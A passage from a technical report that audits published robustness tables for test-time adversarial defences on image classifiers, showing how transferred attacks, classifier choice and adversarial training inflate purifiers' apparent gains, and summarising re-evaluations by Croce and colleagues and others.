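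Read literally, a cross under "Cls" is correct for all three defences, because none of them retrains the classifier it is given. But the column doesn't show how that classifier was trained beforehand. In the ZeroPur comparison, DAJAT on its own has 52.50% robust accuracy and a tick under "Cls", while DAJAT with the defence of Kulkarni and Weng has 54.53% and a cross. The same thing happens on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Wong and colleagues has 26.24% and a tick, and the purifier of Mao and colleagues on that network has 31.32% and a cross. The 31.32% comes from a 20-step PGD attack, although the heading says AutoAttack. The network alone scored 28.52% under that PGD attack, so the purifier added 2.80 points, not the 5.08 that the two rows suggest.

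SOAP has a tick because its classifier trains on an extra task, but this training uses no adversarial examples and takes much less compute than adversarial training. Kulkarni and Weng put the compute for TRADES at 150 to 200 times that of standard training. Someone who chooses a defence by its crosses to avoid compute-heavy training could therefore choose one whose published score depends on the most compute-heavy training in the table.

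Hwang and colleagues measured 1.35% robust accuracy for AID-Purifier on a standard classifier, trained without adversarial training, and 56.05% on the TRADES network. ZeroPur uses a standard classifier, so a table that omits how the classifiers were trained makes ZeroPur look less impressive than it should, at least if every row faced an equally hard attack.

### Evidence from a plain blur

The defences in the table did not face equally hard attacks, as the result for a simple baseline shows. Liu and colleagues also tested a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. In front of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the blur scored 71.29% clean accuracy and 60.35% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its robust accuracy was higher than that of three of the four diffusion purifiers in the same table, including DiffPure at 40.93%.

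A blur is a fixed calculation with an exact, well-behaved gradient. An attacker who knows about it can treat it as an extra layer of a standard network and attack the whole network directly with ordinary APGD. Perturbations that vary smoothly across the image are enough, because averaging leaves them almost unchanged. Such an attack should reduce accuracy to near zero, as it does for other standard networks. A score of 60.35% almost certainly means that the attack was computed on the ResNet-50 without the blur.

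This reading fits the description by Liu and colleagues, who write that the attacks target the "victim classifiers" and treat attacks that take the purifier into account as separate experiments. If ZeroPur's row comes from the same procedure, its 67.09% on ImageNet is also a transfer result, and is more usefully compared with the blur's score, which is 6.74 points lower. DiffPure's developers, however, computed gradients through their purifier. That probably also explains why, with the same architecture, DiffPure scores 70.64% on CIFAR-10 in the ZeroPur comparison but 87.71% in the one by Yeh and colleagues.

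When Liu and colleagues attacked ZeroPur with BPDA on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 68.60% to between 33% and 35% with the WideResNet, and from 69.62% to about 40% with the ResNet-18. Both results are lower than the robust accuracy of every adversarially trained model in their comparison. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the method is less effective against strong adaptive attacks, but the comparison tables use the higher figures.

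### Changing the training images of a standard classifier

Two scores aren't necessarily comparable just because both classifiers are standard. Liu and colleagues trained some of their classifiers with ordinary augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) and others with strong colour changes as well. Neither kind was trained on adversarial examples. With the WideResNet, adding the colour changes raised ZeroPur's robust accuracy from 68.60% to 82.76% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.81% to 85.02%.

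In a published CIFAR-10 comparison with diffusion and other generative purifiers, using a specially trained classifier moves ZeroPur from fifth of seven to first, while the other systems keep their original classifiers. The paper marks the higher score with a dagger and explains it, but the row has a cross under "Cls" even though the result required that classifier.

Most of the lost clean accuracy came from the interaction between the purifier and the classifier. Without ZeroPur, the two WideResNets have clean accuracies of 93.83% and 91.10%, a difference of 2.73 points. Adding ZeroPur lowers the first by 2.02 points and the second by 6.08.

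In the ResNet-18 results, the best classifier also depends on how the purifier is set up. The table gives ZeroPur's robust accuracy with each of two kinds of blur.

| Augmentation in classifier training | Gaussian blur, σ = 1.2 | Median filter, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.20% | 59.38% |
| Crops and flips | 69.62% | 72.27% |
| Strong | 83.84% | 60.74% |

Compared with crops and flips, strong augmentation raises the score by 14 points with the Gaussian blur but lowers it by more than 11 with the median filter. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier's greater tolerance of blurred images, which lets the purifier use a stronger blur. All these scores come from the weaker kind of attack, but the advantage with the Gaussian blur remained under BPDA, where the ResNet-18 still scored about 70%.

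### Tables that hold the classifier fixed

Better tables exist, sometimes in the same papers. Yeh and colleagues also trained the purifier DISCO in two ways, once to reproduce the clean image and once to go a step beyond it. The second version raised robust accuracy from 85.00% to 88.79% with the same standard WideResNet-28-10 under the same non-adaptive AutoAttack, and from 47.37% to 56.34% with VGG16, an older network, under BPDA. Only the purifier's training changed in each comparison, so the improvement is due to the purifier. The scores were lower in the second comparison, but both the classifier and the attack had changed, so the table doesn't show which caused the drop.

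*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also varies only the purifier, using a single ResNet-50 as the classifier. Kulkarni and Weng compare four test-time defences on each of three named classifiers and put the classifier's own score in the first row. Their method gains between 0.89 and 1.76 points, and Anti-Adversary gains nothing. They count an image as broken if any of nine attacks succeeds, three of them computed on the defended system and six transferred from the static model. However, all three classifiers are adversarially trained, so the table doesn't show how these defences would rank on a standard classifier.

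One of their checks shows why both kinds of attack are necessary. Their method normally adds a little noise on the first run of the classifier. With the noise switched off, one version scored 59.00% under AutoAttack run on the defended system, while the classifier alone scored 56.17%. Adding the transferred attacks lowered the defended system's score to 56.12%, the same as the classifier's own score under the same set of attacks.

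### How to audit a comparison table

A reader can find most of these problems with the table and the original papers to hand.

1. Find the checkpoint, meaning the particular set of trained weights behind each score. The name of the architecture is not enough. If a paper reports many combinations, search it for the exact pair of clean and robust accuracies, which is how the AID-Purifier row turns out to involve TRADES and a second purifier.

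2. Look for clean accuracies that don't fit. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches about 94% or 95% on CIFAR-10, so a figure in the eighties may point to adversarial training. It may also be the purifier's doing, as with DiffPure. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so it should also agree between tables. Yeh and colleagues list a purifier called ADP with 93.09% in one table and 86.14% in another, at the same stated noise level, and a reader should find out why before using either row.

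3. Find the static model's score under the strongest attack reported for it, and subtract it from the defended system's lowest score. If the table omits it, it may be in the original paper or, as with DAJAT, a few rows further up under another name.

4. Check which figures the researchers copied. An asterisk or a citation often marks them. Go back to the source for the attack, the perturbation budget and the number of test images, because a copied figure can end up under a heading that doesn't apply to it.

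5. Establish which model the attacker had access to. "Non-adaptive" and "transfer" usually mean the classifier alone, while "white-box" can mean either the classifier or the whole system. Two patterns in the numbers deserve suspicion: a stronger attack that leaves higher accuracy than a weaker one, and a simple fixed filter that appears to make a standard classifier robust.

If the checkpoint or the static score can't be found, the row still shows how a complete system performed under one attack, but it should be left out of any ranking of purifiers.

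## Re-evaluations that compare each defence with its own static model

An audit of a published table can recover the static model's score, but the defence's measured gain over that score is only as reliable as the original papers' attacks. Croce and colleagues instead ran their own attacks on nine test-time defences and their static models. They chose attacks to suit each defence and listed its score beside its static model's. Their attacker knows the defence and all its parameters, but not the random numbers it will draw.

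### Nine defences beside their static models

Six of the nine defences appear earlier in this report: Anti-Adversary, HD, SOAP, AID-Purifier, ADP and the purifier of Mao and colleagues. ADP adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it in ten steps with a trained network, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs.

The other three defences are new here. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) proposes SODEF, which inserts an extra layer near the end of a classifier, where the image's features evolve according to a differential equation. Training places stable resting points near the features of each class, so that a small disturbance should die away. A 2021 defence by Chen, Li and Zhang, called closed-loop control below, corrects every layer's activations to keep them close to patterns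 typical of clean images. ATLD+, by Qian and colleagues, comes with its own specially trained classifier and takes one gradient step on the image to make it look clean to a second network.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. The change is the re-evaluated score minus the static score. The last column gives the time per prediction as a multiple of the static model's.

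| Defence | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model | Change | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 | 8× |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 | 407× |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 | 2× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 | 40× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 | 176× |
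| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 | 59× |
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 | 518× |

The 34.5% listed for closed-loop control in the "Reported" column needs correcting. Croce and colleagues measured that figure when they tried to reproduce the original result with a classifier they had trained themselves, because the developers had published no weights. The developers originally claimed 50% at 2/255 and 11% at 8/255.

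In the first five rows, the static model is robust, and none of the defences improved on it. The re-evaluated scores of these five defences fall in the same order as their static models' scores, and all five are higher than any re-evaluated score in the last four rows. Ranking the nine defences by re-evaluated score therefore largely ranks their classifiers. Ranking them by gain over the static model puts ADP first and AID-Purifier last.

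A robust classifier also makes it hard to see how badly a purifier has failed. Re-evaluation lowered the first five scores, where the classifier was robust, by 7.4 points on average, and the last four, where it was standard, by 41.2. The smaller drop doesn't show that the first five purifiers worked better, because a robust classifier still gets half or more of the images right when the purifier in front of it stops working, whereas a standard classifier has no robustness of its own.

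ADP is the only one of the nine defences with a large gain over its static model. Its developers had attacked it with BPDA, which approximates the gradient. Croce and colleagues noticed that this was unnecessary, because ADP consists of ordinary passes through networks and so has a usable true gradient. They ran ten steps of APGD on that gradient, averaging over 200 random draws at each step, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%. Ten steps is a short attack, so the true figure may well be lower. All five robust static models exceed 33.7% without a purifier, and they run in a fraction of ADP's time. ADP still improves on its own static classifier, which has zero robust accuracy, unless longer attacks remove the gain.

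SOAP and closed-loop control gained much less. SOAP's reported score came from FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, computed on the classifier alone. In the original tests, FGSM often did more damage than the many-step PGD, a sign that PGD was not working properly. Croce and colleagues attacked the purifier too. They averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, rather than using only the gradient at the final purified image, so that the whole sequence moved towards a wrong label. After 1,000 iterations, 3.7% of the images were still classified correctly.

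The developers of closed-loop control had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because it would have to force the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the defence can fail with non-zero corrections. They computed the gradient for the final pass only, with the corrections already added. This approximation lowered the score from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same 20-step PGD as before, and switching to APGD lowered it to 5.6%.

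### Clean images in a transferred attack

SODEF is the clearest example of how a flawed attack can make a defence appear to improve on a robust static model. Kang and colleagues added it to a TRADES classifier and reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76%. Their results for the individual attacks already looked odd. FAB reduced the TRADES classifier's accuracy to 54.18% but SODEF's only to 82.92%, close to its clean accuracy of 85.18%. Square, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks on TRADES and the strongest on SODEF. In another experiment, PGD images computed on a ResNet-18 without SODEF's added layer lowered SODEF's accuracy from 55.59% to 34%. Kang and colleagues suggested masked gradients as a possible reason.

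They had also tried a transfer attack, running AutoAttack on the TRADES classifier and passing the resulting images to SODEF. This is a sensible check in principle, because masked gradients in SODEF can't interfere with an attack on a different model. When Croce and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 images, SODEF scored 60.9% and the static model scored 53.9%.

As with Mao and colleagues' purifier, the cause is that AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails. It also does so when the classifier was already wrong. AutoAttack failed on 539 of the 1,000 images here, and the TRADES classifier gets roughly another 145 wrong without any attack, so about two thirds of the "attacked" images that reached SODEF were clean.

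This puts a floor under the score. Wherever the static model f holds out, the defended system f∘g receives a clean image, and it can only lose that image by mislabelling it clean. Therefore

transferred AutoAttack score ≥ RA(f) − Pr[f holds and f∘g mislabels the clean image].

SODEF's clean accuracy is within half a point of the TRADES classifier's, so the subtracted term is probably tiny. The measured gain could therefore hardly have been negative, however vulnerable SODEF was to perturbations aimed at it. The floor rises with the robustness of the classifier. AutoAttack succeeds on nearly every image against a standard classifier, so almost no clean images remain as failed attacks. The fault therefore favours defences tested on adversarially trained classifiers.

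The images on which AutoAttack succeeds are also easier to correct than they should be. AutoAttack only needs to change the label, so many of these images may lie just across the decision boundary. A small change by the defence can then restore the right label, even though the attack could have pushed the image further within its perturbation budget.

Croce and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with APGD, set to keep the perturbation with the highest loss whether or not the label changed. They ran it on the TRADES classifier for 100 iterations with each of three losses, and counted an image as lost if any of the perturbations fooled SODEF. SODEF's score fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the static model's. SODEF also fell below the static model with ℓ2 perturbations, where the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change. The static model scored 59.1%, while SODEF scored 66.8% under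 transferred AutoAttack and 58.2% under transferred APGD. For a larger classifier with 66.56% robust accuracy on its own, Kang and colleagues had claimed 71.28% with SODEF. Transferred APGD lowered this to 65.02%, and combining it with AutoAttack lowered it to 64.20%.

Two other defences in the study show the same inflation, though a better transfer attack did not remove all of it. For the second column below, the attack software returned a clean image whenever the attack failed. For the third, it always returned the perturbation with the highest loss. Both attacks ran on the static model only.

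| Defence | Static model | Clean image after a failed attack | Highest-loss image every time | Attack that includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% | – |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| HD | 63.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 61.1% |

Fixing the transfer attack reduces the apparent gain from Mao and colleagues' purifier from 7.6 points to 4.5, and attacking the purifier reduces it further to −1.0. The first change accounts for a little over a third of the total drop, and the proportion is similar for HD. Correcting the clean-image fault is therefore necessary but not always sufficient.

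The final attack on Mao and colleagues' purifier combined BPDA with 16 random draws per step. The purifier compares each image with others in the same batch, and Croce and colleagues cut the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one graphics card. This could have weakened the defence, but the smaller batch probably matters little, because the reduced version reproduced the original result under transferred AutoAttack almost exactly (67.0% against 67.79%). In the published code, the attacker controls the comparison images. Croce and colleagues built a version that kept these images secret from the attacker, which should have helped the defence, but they found no gain over the static model even under transfer attacks.

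### Attacks on the defence itself

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) present HD in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* as a way to enhance adversarially trained models. Most of their evidence came from perturbations computed on the static model, against which HD added 2 to 4 points. They also tried an attack on the full system, but it didn't account for the random starting point of HD's adjustments.

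Attacking HD properly takes a lot of compute, because HD needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes to classify one image, and an attacker must repeat them at every step of the attack. To reduce this, Croce and colleagues attacked a shortened HD that takes 5 steps instead of 20. They used BPDA, averaged the gradients over four random starts, and then tested the finished perturbations on the full version. They did this with three adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, by Gowal and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

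| Classifier | Static model | HD, attack on the static model | HD, attack on the shortened HD | HD, either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Under the transfer attack, HD appears to add 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points, with the biggest gain on the weakest classifier. Three classifiers are too few to establish a pattern, but comparing HD with another purifier under this attack would give very different results depending on which of the three was used. Under the worst of both attacks, the changes are −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2. The +0.2 is smaller than the variation between HD's random runs (0.28).

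Wu and colleagues had not released their code, so Croce and colleagues obtained these results with a reimplementation. It matched the published figures under AutoAttack's default settings, which is reasonable evidence that they tested the same method.

AID-Purifier looks useful or harmful depending on the attack. Hwang and colleagues had reported a gain of about one point on a classifier trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. In the re-evaluation, the same kind of classifier had 49.3% robust accuracy alone, 56.0% with the purifier when the perturbations were computed against the classifier alone, and 43.8% with the purifier when APGD with BPDA attacked both parts. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 23.3%, 32.3% and 18.2%.

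Hwang and colleagues tested AID-Purifier against an adaptive attack that used a weighted sum of two objectives to raise the classification loss and steer the purifier's detector network at the same time. The attack was no more effective than one that ignored the purifier, so they concluded that AID-Purifier was robust to it. Croce and colleagues instead conclude that an adaptive attack that brings no advantage probably needs more work.

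### Equal scores with and without Anti-Adversary

Anti-Adversary's purifier almost never changes the classifier's label, so the classifier has practically the same adversarial examples with and without it. Croce and colleagues checked this with two attacks that don't depend on the purifier's gradients. RayS, with 10,000 queries per image, left 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the purifier. Perturbations transferred from the classifier left 63.7% in both cases.

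Neither number is a good estimate of the classifier's robustness. Alfarra and colleagues had measured 60.53% for an AWP classifier of this kind under AutoAttack, so both attacks missed some adversarial examples. But they missed the same number, and the resulting difference of zero agrees with the theoretical argument.

Equal scores would mean much less without that argument. Alfarra and colleagues had run their own decision-based attack and got 86.0% both with and without the purifier. Their attack was too weak for this to show that the purifier adds nothing. It barely lowered the clean accuracy of about 88%, while AutoAttack brings the static model down to about 60%. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attack was misused or run for too few iterations. The static score can also show when an attack isn't working, because its true value is fairly well known.

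Alfarra and colleagues anticipated the objection that the purifier adds no worst-case robustness. They argue that when two systems tie in the worst case, one should prefer the system that better resists attackers who can only query it. Under Square, one such query-only attack, AWP's accuracy fell to 66.2% without the purifier but only to 80.7% with it. Under NES, which estimates gradients from the model's output scores, a standard classifier's accuracy fell to 4.8% without the purifier but only to 72.7% with it.

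The RayS result weakens that case considerably. Square and NES rely on confidence scores, which the purifier distorts. An attacker who can query the model can instead use RayS, which worked as well with the purifier as without it. The advantage therefore depends on the attacker choosing a method that the purifier disrupts.

### Adversarially trained classifiers that are not robust

To compare defences more fairly, we could sort them by whether their classifier is adversarially trained, but that label would be misleading in two cases from the re-evaluation.

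The first is ATLD+. Qian and colleagues trained its classifier with a form of adversarial training that uses images perturbed to fool a discriminator network, instead of images perturbed to raise the classification loss. The classifier scored 65.40% against a 100-step attack, but 7.7% under APGD with a cross-entropy loss and a second loss that tried nine target classes in turn. Qian and colleagues had noted that the classifier alone breaks under AutoAttack. They reported 65.07% robustness for the final system and credited most of it to the purifying step.

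This looked wrong early on, because the full system had resisted perturbations computed on its own classifier better than those computed on a separate adversarially trained model. Adversarial examples computed on a model are normally more effective against it than those from another model, so the classifier was probably obscuring its gradients. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the purifying step, which is a single differentiable operation, and restarted APGD 100 times, reducing the defended system's accuracy to 12.6%.

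The gain attributed to the purifier depends on which of these numbers one subtracts. It is −0.3 points with the weak attack on the classifier and the transferred attack on the system, 57.4 points with the strong attack on the classifier only, and 4.9 points with strong attacks on both. In a table with a column for adversarial training, ATLD+ would get a tick, and readers might compare it with HD or SODEF even though the ATLD+ classifier is nearly as fragile as a standard one.

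The second case is AID-Purifier on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. This was by far its best result in the original paper. Hwang and colleagues reported 22.63% accuracy under attack for a classifier trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and 49.85% with the purifier in front of it. The purifier also raised clean accuracy by 22 points, which would be strange if the classifier had been properly trained.

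At a budget of 12/255, Croce and colleagues measured 10.5% robust accuracy for the same classifier alone. With AID-Purifier, it had 29.1% under their usual attack and 25.0% after 1,000 iterations with ten restarts, so the purifier made this classifier about 14.5 points more robust. They also trained another classifier by ordinary adversarial training, which reached more than 40% robust and 86% clean accuracy without a purifier. Its robust accuracy was at least 15 points higher than that of the defended system.

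Both results are correct, but they apply to different questions. The 14.5 points are the relevant result for someone who has to use a poorly trained classifier. That classifier is the wrong control for testing whether a purifier adds anything to adversarial training, because the purifier may only be making up for a weakness that better training would have fixed without adding computation at prediction time. An evaluator needs to measure the static model with a strong attack, then compare the result with what similar networks achieve with the same training method.

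### Earlier cases of a defence weakening adversarial training

The pattern was familiar by 2022. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so an attacker can't take its gradient directly. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

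Perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model had already lowered that accuracy to 67%, which suggested that the direct attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding and lowered it to 30%. In the same study, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no encoding, kept 47% accuracy. Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding had 0% accuracy rather than the claimed 50%. The encoding therefore gave no protection on its own and lowered accuracy by 17 points when combined with adversarial training.

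*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr and colleagues, reports a similar result for the defence in *ME-Net* (2019), which drops random pixels from an image and reconstructs it. The defence came in two versions, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy against an attack that used BPDA but ignored the randomness. Accuracy fell to 32% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step. The same ResNet-18 architecture gets over 40% with adversarial training alone.

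Unlike those of Croce and colleagues, these two comparisons use a separately trained network as the control, because the defence takes part in training and one can't simply switch it off. The loss could therefore come from the training as much as from the defence at prediction time. Both groups of researchers blame the training. Adversarial training uses an attack to generate examples, and if that attack can't get past the defence, the examples are too easy and the classifier never learns to resist harder ones. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a recurring problem with defences that add adversarial training.

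They also compared the version of ME-Net that used standard training with its own classifier. The full system had 15% robust accuracy under their best attack. When they attacked the classifier without the preprocessing, they expected its accuracy to collapse, but they couldn't get it below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, so it accounted for about two thirds of ME-Net's remaining accuracy. Anyone who assumed that a network trained without adversarial examples had zero robust accuracy would have credited all 15 points to the preprocessing.

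Tramèr and colleagues also tested Mixup Inference, which blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. Its developers applied it to an adversarially trained classifier that scores 42.5% alone, and reported about 57% under an adaptive attack. Their attack computed several perturbations without accounting for the blending, then averaged them. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients during the attack, the score fell to 43.9%. They thought more repetitions would probably lower it further, but stopped because of the computing time.

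### Later re-evaluations and developers' replies

Kulkarni and Weng's comparison on three adversarially trained classifiers also covers HD and SODEF, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. HD changed the classifiers' robust accuracy by −0.33, +0.10 and −0.40 points, and SODEF changed it by −0.34, +0.50 and −0.07. These results support the main finding of Croce and colleagues, but with ten times as many images, the two defences appear closer to ineffective than harmful.

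Kulkarni and Weng's own defence is the main exception to the pattern that test-time defences do not improve on a robust static model. The better of its two versions gained between 0.84 and 3.00 points on eleven classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gains under AutoAttack alone were often about twice as large, for example 3.44 points instead of 1.76 on one WideResNet. When Kulkarni and Weng kept randomly chosen neurons instead of the important ones, the gain disappeared, so it does not come from running the classifier twice. But they also designed the attacks on their defence. Every reported score that Croce and colleagues overturned had also come from attacks designed by the defence's own creators, and a gain of one or two points is small enough for one better attack to remove.

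Developers have mostly accepted results of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the developers of all thirteen defences in their study, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. Croce and colleagues thank the developers for answering their questions but don't report whether the developers agreed with the findings.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) presents an attack that succeeds against a defence called Sabre once one line of Sabre's code is corrected. Sabre's developers objected on grounds of scope. They replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean picking the most effective existing attack for each image. They regarded attacks designed specifically against Sabre as future work, and gradient-free attacks as outside their threat model. Researchers are free to study a limited attacker, but the resulting score can't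 be compared with one obtained by an attacker who knows the defence. It is also a poor basis for calculating a defence's gain over its static model, because existing attacks already work well on most static models and often fail on defended ones.

### How far the results reach

Croce and colleagues computed most of their scores on 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points for an accuracy near 50%. Testing both systems on the same images narrows the margin for the difference between them, but the amount depends on how many images each system gets right that the other gets wrong, and the published results don't include those counts. The losses of 1.0, 1.7 and 2.0 points are therefore weak evidence that the defences do harm. The evidence that they don't help is stronger, because a better attack could only lower the defended scores. It could lower the static scores too,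 but probably not by much, since the standard attacks are reliable on ordinary networks.

The choice of defences is a bigger limitation. Croce and colleagues picked nine to cover the main types, and they don't claim that test-time defences can't work. They list 14 more that they did not evaluate, some because other researchers had already analysed them and others because they appeared during the study. They tested most of the nine with only one CIFAR-10 classifier, usually whichever had published weights. The five defences on robust classifiers and the four on fragile ones use different methods, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the classifier.

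DiffPure is among the 14. The defence most similar to it in the study is ADP, which had the largest gain of the nine, but Croce and colleagues tested ADP only in front of a standard classifier.

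## Experiments that change the classifier behind a purifier

Croce and colleagues tested most of their nine defences with a single classifier, so their study can't show how those defences would have scored with another. Testing this requires replacing only the classifier and keeping the purifier and attack the same. Several papers on generative purifiers include this experiment, usually to show that the purifier works with any classifier, but the results also show how much a purifier's score depends on the classifier its developers chose.

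### Changing the architecture

Most of these experiments swap one standard classifier for another with a different architecture. Neither classifier has any real robustness of its own, so the score and the gain over the static model are practically the same number. Nie and colleagues checked this for two of the classifiers they used with DiffPure. AutoAttack left 0.00% accuracy on both the WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-50 for ImageNet. When they put DiffPure in front and ran AutoAttack on the whole system, they obtained these results:

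| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07% | 71.29% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% |

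DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, while the other classifiers are convolutional networks. DiffPure adds slightly more noise in the first row than in the next two, so the purifier differs slightly between them. The CIFAR-10 scores still differ by only 1.3 points and the ImageNet scores by 3.5, which suggests that the architecture hardly matters.

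Nie and colleagues also argue that DiffPure's advantage over adversarial training is larger on the transformer, DeiT-S, at 7.68 points compared with 3.04 on ResNet-50. But slightly more than half of that increase arises because the best adversarially trained model is weaker in the DeiT-S comparison. It scores 35.50% instead of 37.89%, which is 2.39 points lower, while DiffPure's own score is 2.25 points higher with DeiT-S than with ResNet-50.

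The architecture matters far more in a later experiment with a stronger attack. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps of PGD, using the full gradient averaged over 20 random draws at each step. DiffPure scored 42.2% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 42.4% with a WideResNet-28-10, but only 25.0% with a vision transformer. Without a purifier, the transformer has 90.6% clean accuracy and the larger WideResNet has 97.02%, so a gap of about 6 points in clean accuracy accompanies a gap of 17 points in robust accuracy under the same purifier, budget and attack.

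Li and colleagues don't explain the drop. The transformer may tolerate the purifier's leftover errors less well. A table that marks both classifiers as "standard" would hide the cause, whatever it is, and a purifier tested only with this transformer would look much worse than it does with either WideResNet.

An experiment in *AMRM-Pure* shows that clean accuracy doesn't always give a warning either. Its purifiers use a model that fills in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations disrupt this process, so the purifier adjusts the image by gradient steps until the model can reconstruct it well. The paper tests two such models, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and a diffusion model called MaskDiT, along with a version of each that the model's developers fine-tuned on a classification loss. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under the same kind of 200-step attack.

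| Purifier | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | SVHN, WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 40.53% | 42.21% | 27.59% | 17.11% |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 45.15% | 47.92% | 39.15% | 40.79% |
| MaskDiT | 50.57% | 52.07% | 46.57% | 46.03% |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 62.13% | 63.94% | 55.90% | 56.02% |

The paper reports better results with the larger network. This is true on CIFAR-10, where every score rises by 1.5 to 2.8 points. On SVHN, however, the plain MAE purifier loses more than 10 points with the larger network, while its clean accuracy rises slightly, from 94.54% to 94.97%. A misprint is unlikely, because robust accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations also falls, from 55.29% to 32.75%.

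The ranking of the four purifiers is the same in every column, so either classifier is enough to identify the best one. But the size of the differences depends on the classifier. Fine-tuning the MAE purifier appears to add 11.6 points on SVHN with the smaller classifier and 23.7 with the larger one.

Matching the architecture is therefore necessary for a fair comparison but, as ZeroPur's results with differently augmented training images showed, not sufficient.

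### Purifiers trained with a classifier in the loop

The fine-tuned purifiers in that table depend on a classifier in another way, because a classifier took part in their training. AToP is a simple example of how this works. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start with a network that can restore damaged images. The defence first damages the input with Gaussian noise and missing patches, which should destroy much of the perturbation, and then lets the network g restore it. Lin and colleagues fine-tune g to minimise

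L(g) = L_restore(g) + λ · L_class( f(g(t(x + δ))), y ),

where t is the random damage, L_restore is the network's original restoration loss and L_class is the classifier's loss on the purified image. The perturbation δ comes from the single-step attack FGSM, and λ is 0.1. Only the weights of g change, and those of f stay frozen.

With the same WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.73% to 59.18% for a purifier built on an autoencoder, and from 59.57% to 72.85% for one built on a generative adversarial network (GAN). The classifier didn't change, so the improvement comes from the new weights of g. It may still be specific to this pairing of purifier and classifier. Lin and colleagues note that the purifier may reproduce part of the perturbation as long as the classifier gives the right label. Whether a purified image is clean enough therefore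 depends on the classifier.

ADBM applies a related idea to DiffPure's diffusion model. That model learned to remove Gaussian noise from clean images, but in DiffPure it receives a noisy version of an attacked image. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on attacked images, using the loss

E ‖ c(t) · δ + z − h(xₜ, t) ‖².

Here xₜ is the noisy image at diffusion time t, z is the Gaussian noise, δ is the adversarial perturbation and h is the network's estimate of what to remove. The weight c(t) shrinks to zero as t does, so the network learns to remove the perturbation gradually along with the noise. To find δ, Li and colleagues pass the network's estimate of the clean image to a frozen classifier and run three PGD steps that raise the classifier's loss. The classifier in the main version is a WideResNet-70-16.

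ADBM reached 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues used the classifier to generate the training perturbations, and 44.0% when they didn't. DiffPure reached 42.2%. But the classifier alone doesn't explain the improvement, because ADBM's score also fell to about 44% when the researchers kept the classifier but let the noise or the diffusion time vary while computing a perturbation.

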